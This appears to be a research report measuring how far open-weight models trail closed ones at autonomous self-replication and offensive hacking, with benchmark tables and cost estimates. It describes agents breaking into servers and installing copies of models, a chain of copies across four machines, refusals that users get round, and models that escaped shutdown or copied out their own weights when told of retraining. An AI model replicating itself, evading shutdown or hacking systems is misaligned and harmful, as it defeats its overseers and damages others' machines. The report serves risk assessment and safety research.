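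These figures also show that an open model can trail by a short time and still score far lower. Qwen3.6-27B scored between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Palisade had tested it by 7 May, so it trailed the first closed model to reach its level by about three months at most. Yet it scored 48 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had about four successes for every failure, while Qwen3.6-27B had about one for every two. That is an eightfold difference in odds, or about 370 points on CAISI's scale. The gap was this large because closed models' scores rose through most of the range in a single release, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

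### Where the runs failed

Splitting each run at the moment when the agent gained full control of the target gives a different picture of the gap.

| Model | Gained full control | Produced a working copy, once in control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% (6 of 37) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 83% (29 of 35) |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 0% (0 of 45) |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 0% (0 of 77) |
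| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 35% (12 of 34) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 30% (9 of 30) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% (0 of 9) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 16% (4 of 25) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 57% (16 of 28) |

Every closed model, even those from mid-2025, broke in more reliably than every open-weight one. The ranking is mixed for the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.6 still did best, but Qwen3.6-27B did better than GPT-5.4 and much better than the older closed models. Those older models got into the machine nearly every time but usually failed to get a large model running. GPT-5 transferred the weights in 20 runs but never started the model. Opus 4.5 started the software in 26 runs but got an answer from the model in only 6.

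The closed models' most consistent advantage was in hacking, even against very easy targets. The gap would probably be wider against harder targets, although Palisade didn't test any. The second half of the process is closer to routine system administration, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make open-weight models good at that.

### Problems with the comparison

All the closed models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, about 119 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own, smaller files and ran on a single chip, while Qwen3.5-122B needed two. This difference may explain some of Qwen3.6-27B's success after the break-in. The fairest comparison is between the closed models and Qwen3.5-122B, since they all had to install the same weights. Once in control, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 30% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's 35% and well below Opus 4.6's 83%.

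The harnesses differed too. A closed model worked as one agent throughout. An open-weight model broke in and then launched a second agent to do the copying, because a single agent risked running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. But Qwen3.5-122B launched its second agent in only 15 of the 30 runs where it controlled the target, and 9 of those 15 produced a working copy. Its score might have been much higher if the harness had handled the handover automatically. Air and colleagues also didn't tune the harness or the prompts for any particular open-weight model, or train any model for the task, which a determined user could do.

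A larger problem is that the Qwen models weren't the best open-weight models of the time. Palisade didn't test Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are much bigger and both date from about April 2026. The experiment compared the leading closed models with open-weight models that run on one or two rented chips, so 33% is better read as a minimum for what open-weight models could do that spring. Small models still deserve particular attention, because a bigger model may be better at hacking, but it has more data to transfer and fewer machines can run it.

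Refusals are the last complication, and they were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Counting each refusal as a failure changes the rates as follows:

| Model | Leaving out refusals | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% (29 of 40) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% (16 of 59) |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% (12 of 82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% (6 of 43) |
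| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% (9 of 124) |

Qwen3.6-27B, which had been level with GPT-5.4, is now 12 points ahead, though the margin of error is about 14 points. Qwen3.5-122B, which had been slightly ahead of Opus 4.5, is now behind it. Opus 4.6 remains far ahead.

The right column depends on what the reader wants to know. The rate without refusals is the better guide to ability and to misuse of an open-weight model, since a user can get round the refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third, and the researchers think the third target's name set off many of those refusals. A safeguard that depends so much on a name won't delay a patient attacker for long. Refusals are somewhat more effective in a closed model, because the developer's filters and monitoring add protection. A mixed comparison, 33% for Qwen3.6-27B and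 15% for GPT-5.4, is therefore defensible as a guide to what an ordinary user could get each model to do, but it would be misleading as a measure of skill.

### From one copy to many

The worry is about copies that make further copies, since a single copy on a second machine isn't much of a threat. Palisade tested this in two ways.

In the first, the researchers saved the machine an agent had set up, gave the new copy of Qwen3.5-122B a fresh target with a different weakness, then repeated the process. The copies broke in about as well as the original, but end-to-end success fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

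In the second, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers stopped the experiment there. If each step had a one in three chance of success, all three would succeed about 4% of the time. The completed chain proves that an open-weight model can do this, but a single run can't show how often it would succeed.

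Outside a laboratory, a copy that fails on one machine can try another. Suppose each copy attempts *n* machines and succeeds on each with probability *p*. It then makes *np* new copies on average, and the population grows only if *np* is greater than 1. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, a copy would need to attempt two machines. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% it would need more than three, and at the third step's 6% about sixteen. In this simple model, the gap between open-weight and closed models is a few extra attempts. Whether the copies spread depends on how many machines are both vulnerable and powerful enough, and on whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

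Palisade's tests were far easier than real-world attacks would be. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and kept its login details where an intruder would find them. None had a firewall for web traffic, a limit on repeated requests, or software to detect intruders. The agent also knew its target's address. In the real world, it would have to search the internet for servers with the right chips, enough disk space and a weakness it could exploit. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it.

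Outside experts made similar criticisms. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI system acting on its own than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

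These objections seem right about the absolute rates, which are almost no guide to the chance of success against a well-run network. They are less persuasive against the finding that a model small enough for one chip can run the whole process without help. Also, not all real networks have moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues observed that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite the security company Mandiant's estimate that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion.

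### Later tests

Five months after Palisade, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, published the newest test of open-weight models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 installed a model on all eight machines in an isolated network in four of five runs, and on seven in the other.

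That is much higher than Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, but the tests aren't comparable. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps. In Palisade's experiment, the open-weight models fell furthest behind the closed ones at breaking in. GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself. Like Opus 4.6 in Palisade's test, it spread a separate model, in this case one with 8 billion weights, about a hundredth of its own size.

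The result is still relevant to the gap, because a closed model can't do noticeably better than 39 out of 40. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6, and had caught up on tasks this easy. Tests would now need targets with real defences to tell the best open-weight and closed models apart. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.2, which is one more reason for an outside group to repeat the work.

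Much of the study concerns smaller models and cheaper machines. Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they string them together. Yet Qwen3.6-27B had already completed Palisade's process in a third of its runs. The difference may come from the hardware, since Palisade's targets were servers with data-centre chips, on which installing a model is relatively easy. In Zhou and Freeman's study, a model with 9 billion weights got another model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

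The search for suitable servers would matter less if a model could run on household devices. The researchers themselves set up a model with 26 billion weights across fifteen cheap television boxes, each running a part of it. 华尔街见闻 reports a speed of 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that rate a reply of a thousand tokens takes about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many thousands for a single break-in. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a population of copies on such devices to take days to double, but they also think it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

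*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) uses the term in another sense. The models had to write a program that copies itself, and they passed if the copy's own copy still worked. Five flagship models passed, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion weights, one of them Qwen3.6-27B. None of the eighteen smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines passed. Model size seems to have mattered more here than whether the weights were public. The task is very different from breaking into a server, but the results are consistent with the Anthropic study.

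### Do models try to copy themselves?

In nearly all these tests, a person told the agent to replicate. There is less evidence on whether models replicate without being told to, and that evidence is older.

The largest comparison comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of keeping its own service available on a cluster of machines, while an automatic process kept shutting down instances of it. The instructions told the agent to take "appropriate measures" and didn't mention replication. Adding instances to the existing group didn't help, because the process would remove those too. To keep the service running, the agent had to set up a new, separate group.

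The six closed variants did this in an average of 32% of runs, compared with 4% for the fifteen open-weight variants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20% each. Thirteen of the open-weight variants never did it.

The experiment can't show that closed models have a stronger urge to survive, because the agent was assigned to keep the service running and setting up a separate group was the correct way to do it. A high escape rate therefore reflects competence at least as much as inclination. Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model, launched new instances in every run but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the group that the process was shutting down. Many of the other open-weight variants were small models that weren't capable enough for the task.

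Excessive copying is a better sign of a troubling tendency, and both closed and open-weight models did it. Claude Sonnet 4 went beyond three instances in 90% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, and Mistral Small 3.1 in 70%. Nine open-weight variants either never attempted an instance beyond that limit or failed before reaching it.

A tenth model, DeepSeek-R1, also stayed within it and didn't react to the shutdowns in most runs. All these models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

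Circumstances seem to matter more than whether the weights are public. In an earlier version of the experiment, without the repeated shutdowns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was zero. In some of Pan and colleagues' trials with open-weight models, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. Both experiments made replication an obvious way for the agent to finish its work. AISI, which tests for the same abilities without that pressure, had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

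Training can also shift a model's tendency to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite a study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus learned from training documents that Anthropic was going to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Anyone who has an open-weight model could train it in the same way.

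## How far behind are open-weight models at autonomous hacking?

In Palisade's experiment, open-weight models did worst at the part of replication that required hacking. Tests of hacking alone mostly put them four to seven months behind the best closed models in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap is smaller on short, self-contained tasks than on long attacks against whole networks, where open-weight models still score far below closed ones.

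### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI tested both kinds of work in July 2026. Each of its 70 short tasks requires a particular skill, such as analysing a program without its source code. Eighteen are within reach of a technically trained person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

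GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Eight expert tasks are too few to rule out a difference at that level, but the overall comparison seems reliable, because the open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

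To test long attacks, AISI gave each model ten runs at "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when new. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, which is outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

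AISI treats the results from its ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The lag is also a coarse measure here. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out three months apart, so an open-weight model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 can look three months further behind than one that matches it. That one release accounts for the difference between four and seven months for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 did better a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

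Ten runs per model are enough to show that Kimi K3 was less reliable than the best closed model, but not by how much. Kimi K3 succeeded once, which gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 40% for its success rate, and the closed model succeeded seven times, which gives about 40 to 89%. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if a person directed it to and gave it a way in. The test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal that was put there deliberately, so Kimi K3 would probably succeed much less often against a well-run company.

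### Building exploits

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 possible capabilities that its exploits achieve. These range from reaching the faulty code to the most severe, running any code the attacker chooses.

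On 8 July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

Based on these results and older benchmarks, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. This agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. CAISI measured a longer lag, six months, for GLM-5.2's general ability, so hacking isn't always where open-weight models trail the most.

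Open-weight models' scores on ExploitBench then improved quickly. The table gives scores from CAISI, one of them from joint work with AISI, and from Japan's AI Safety Institute. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported the Japanese institute's scores and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3.

| Model | Weights | Released | CAISI | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
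| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | April 2026 | 57.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | April 2026 | 40.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | by July 2026 | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | June 2026 | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | open | July 2026 | 32% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | open | August 2026 | about 61% | 52.1% |

CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts at each task, which raises the score, while the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt. The 61% therefore doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 was better than Mythos Preview. But even the Japanese institute's score for GLM-5.3 is about two and a half times GLM-5.2's, and well above the institute's score for Opus 4.8.

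Average scores can hide a difference in the most severe outcomes. In July, Kimi K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 did so on seven. It would probably have managed a few more with extra attempts, but the results suggest that the best closed models were still ahead at finishing an exploit.

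The Japanese institute might have reported the opposite, that GLM-5.3 was harmless, if it hadn't checked the logs. In its first run, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, worse than GLM-5.2. The researchers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it built there earned nothing. They changed three harness settings, which controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode was explicitly on, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2, retested in the same way, rose only from 2.80 to 3.37. A low score for an open-weight model is weak evidence of low ability unless the tester has checked for this kind of failure.

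In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 also came close to the company's strongest models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model can build complete exploits by itself, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the two government institutes also found a large improvement.

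The Japanese institute noted two limits of ExploitBench. It runs V8 alone, whereas an attacker must also get past a real browser's other layers of protection. The flaws are also public, so a model may have seen explanations of them in training. Both limits are less reassuring in light of an October study, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users.

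### Attacks with several stages

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has evaluated several open-weight models on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios draw on real incidents. An agent has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario. GLM-5.2 had often got through the early stages but never finished one. Neither model solved anything on FrontierCyber, a harder set in which the agent looks for unknown flaws in real software.

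GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. In those, it moved between machines and wrote and repaired its own tools, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. The difference in scenarios makes the exact gap uncertain, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

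These results also suggest a lag of roughly seven months. At the end of 2025, every model that Irregular had publicly evaluated scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Pogorelec says the progress Irregular saw in closed models began with GPT-5.2, released that December. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July 2026. This method probably overstates the lag slightly because, as *how far behind are open models* points out, the first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky, and testers usually try more closed models than open-weight ones.

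### Why the lag is longer for long attacks

A simple model shows how small differences in reliability add up. Suppose an agent gets through each step of an attack with probability *p*, and the run ends at its first failure. Over *n* steps, the average number it completes is

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ = *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ) / (1 − *p*).

With 32 steps, GLM-5.2's average of 11 corresponds to *p* = 92%, Kimi K3's 17 to about 96%, and the leading closed models' 28.5 to about 99.3%. On a three-step task, Kimi K3 would succeed 88% of the time and the closed models 98%. Over the whole attack, Kimi K3 would succeed about 25% of the time and the closed models about 79%, so the gap grows from ten points to more than fifty. Those predictions are reasonably close to the observed results, one run in ten for Kimi K3 and six or seven in ten for the closed models, given how few runs there were.

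This explains why the score gap is wide on long attacks, but it doesn't fully explain the longer lag. If GLM-5.2 were as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would also do as well over 32 steps. But the two were level on AISI's short tasks and not on its range.

The short tasks may be too crude to detect the difference. A set of 70 tasks can't reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 96% of the time from one that succeeds 98%. But if the agents succeeded at those rates on each step of a 32-step task, the first would finish 27% of its runs and the second 52%.

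The other possibility is that long attacks require abilities that short tasks hardly use, such as remembering what the agent learned hours earlier or abandoning a plan that isn't working. Irregular favours this explanation. It found that Kimi K3 already had most of the basic security knowledge and that the best closed models were ahead mainly in staying reliable and efficient over a long operation. It also says Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 partly because it was better at keeping track of an attack and recovering from failed approaches.

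AISI couldn't tell whether the models it tested stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they lost track of the overall task. The cause affects how long the extra lag is likely to last. Longer practice and a better harness might fix a planning problem fairly quickly, and they would help with many kinds of attack at once. A missing technical skill would hold a model back only on networks that required that skill.

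### How GLM-5.3 can lead one test and trail on others

Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* says this was higher than the scores of two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) notes that it was also slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.) But GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, even in Z.ai's own tests. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also says that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

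After finding a flaw, an attacker has to build a working exploit, get past other defences and move through the network. A model can be excellent at finding flaws and still be much weaker at all of these later steps.

It is also fairer to call it level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym than ahead. On a test with a thousand tasks, chance alone would typically move a score of 84% by about one percentage point, which is more than the gap between the two models. Mythos 5's score also dates from its own release, so the harness and time limits may have differed.

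Training probably explains why GLM-5.3 caught up first at finding flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments to improve this skill. Finding flaws is convenient to practise because a developer can check automatically whether a model has found a known flaw. A 20-hour attack on a network takes far longer to simulate and gives the model less frequent feedback.

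Memory may also play a part. In a separate test, Irregular put new flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Pogorelec, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed. This would help much less with private software it had never seen. Irregular has seen closed models use memory this way too, so memory alone can't explain why GLM-5.3 beat them, but it is a reason to discount every model's high scores on public code.

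The model does seem able to find flaws. Z.ai says it worked with Chinese universities and security companies to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects using the model. SC Media reports that some were about 40 years old. Z.ai did not run closed models on the same projects, so the count doesn't show how far the model lags behind them.

### What an attack costs

AISI, like CAISI, sets its token limits without adjusting for price, and open-weight models are much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on its range would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

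The savings on short tasks were similar or larger. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison for the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

One Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs with V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had a 1% chance of completing an attack on each run, 71 independent runs would give it about an even chance of at least one success. More runs would not help if it lacked a skill that the attack required. Failed attempts have no consequences on AISI's range, but on a real network each one may alert someone.

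Newer open-weight models seem to process more tokens but are still fairly cheap to run. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 processed an average of 11.3 million tokens before an exploit reached the lowest of five levels, more than Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞 puts the estimated cost at $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. All 41 tasks together cost about $679 and took 74 hours.

Models can complete much longer hacking tasks when given a larger token budget. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, with two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex have an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert about three hours. When Lyptus allowed GPT-5.3-Codex ten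 million tokens, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

Lyptus's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts open-weight models 5.7 months behind the best models, based on GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai. The best models' horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5's should have been about half as long, or an hour and a half. Using five times as many tokens increased the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at that rate. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up the 5.7-month lag by using five times as many.

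Because open-weight models have lower prices, a lag of several months on a test with equal limits may be shorter in practice for an attacker who can wait and try again. The lower prices don't make an open-weight model as capable as a closed one with the same token budget.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The table brings the estimates together. The figure for Irregular is the rough calculation from GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3.

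| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | internal tests | models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder, spring 2026 | time horizon on 291 tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | more than 7 |
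| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | several hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Irregular, 2026 | first completed scenario | Kimi K3 | about 7 |
| CAISI, in AsiaOne, September 2026 | hacking assessment | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The last column can't be read as a trend because the tests and the methods of counting both change. For example, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Barry put it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

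Both could be nearly right, because a small disagreement about GLM-5.3's score could become a large disagreement about its lag. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend when it appeared in April. An open-weight model released in August that just matched Mythos Preview would be four months behind. One that fell slightly short would be compared with the best models of February, which would put it six months behind.

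When the lag was measured may add to the difference, since a four-month lag in August would have grown to about six months by mid-October if no better open-weight model had come out.

Comparisons by a single organisation are more reliable. AISI estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026, which is the best direct evidence that the gap has narrowed. However, the earlier tests were internal, and the newer figures cover only two open-weight models, one of which was more than seven months behind on the long attack.

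CAISI estimated the lag at about four months both times, but open-weight models had to improve very quickly over the summer to keep it constant, because closed models had made an unusually large advance in April. AISI warned in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match that advance. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched much of it in August, at least at building exploits.

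The evidence on long attacks is less clear. In Irregular's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed no scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three about two months later. But GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, completed nearly all of a similar set. The time between closed and open-weight models' first successes can shrink even as closed models become far more reliable.

Open-weight models probably caught up somewhat between 2025 and the summer of 2026, especially on short tasks and exploit building. The evidence that the gap has narrowed further since then is weak. The newest open-weight model in these comparisons, GLM-5.3, came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo. A good result for one of those three on AISI's range would be stronger evidence of narrowing than another high score on CyberGym, because the range tests whether a model can combine separate skills.

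## Why do closed models lead, and will the lead last?

Closed models lead mainly because the companies that build them have more computing power (compute) for both training and research. Other developers stay within several months of them because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Whether the lead lasts depends a good deal on how long the leaders can keep their newest methods secret.

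### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the methods stay the same, more operations generally produce a more capable model. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, in units of 10²⁴ operations, and each model's score on Epoch's index.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
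| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | open | December 2025 | 4.4 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5, which came out almost six months later and scored slightly lower. This fits the idea that more compute gives developers a head start. But Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored no better, and GPT-4 took almost four times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored 22 points lower. The date of a training run and the team's skill clearly matter a great deal too.

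Estimates for the newest models are less complete. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no estimate, including many of the latest. Our World in Data, which draws on that database, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest figure, about 940 in the table's units. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Open-weight training runs have probably grown too, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 according to scaling01.

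### Research compute, money and chips

AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Large experiments matter because some methods bring large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small training run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that can afford only the small test could easily discard the design.

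Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, but that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

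Money also helps developers hire researchers. Epoch puts junior researchers' pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Lambert expects money to become a bigger problem for open-weight developers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicted that Chinese developers could have trouble raising funds before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. Z.ai may be an exception, as Lambert reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company's yearly revenue has reached $1 billion, largely from installing models on customers' own machines.

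American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, whose own chip industry is behind. Chinese companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. The controls don't explain why Amazon's Ergo also trails the best closed models.

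### Keeping the best models closed

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5. The open-weight model scored nine points lower on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI has found that the best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals roughly eight months of progress. OpenAI had the same knowledge available for both models, but its open-weight model trailed because the company chose to publish a much smaller model than GPT-5.

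Developers have a commercial reason to keep their best models closed, because competitors can sell access to a published model without having paid to train it. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its strongest ones closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it came out in April 2026.

Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 152.6 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model that month, scored 151.0. If Meta had published the weights, the open-weight frontier would have been about six weeks further ahead, though the uncertainty in the two scores is larger than the difference between them. The gap between open and closed models would widen if Moonshot or Z.ai stopped publishing weights, even if their models kept improving. Companies also move towards openness, as Baidu did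 when it published ERNIE 4.5 after earlier favouring closed models, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

### Methods spread and training gets cheaper

When a company succeeds at something, its rivals learn that it can be done, and often roughly how. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, though little information about its design was public.

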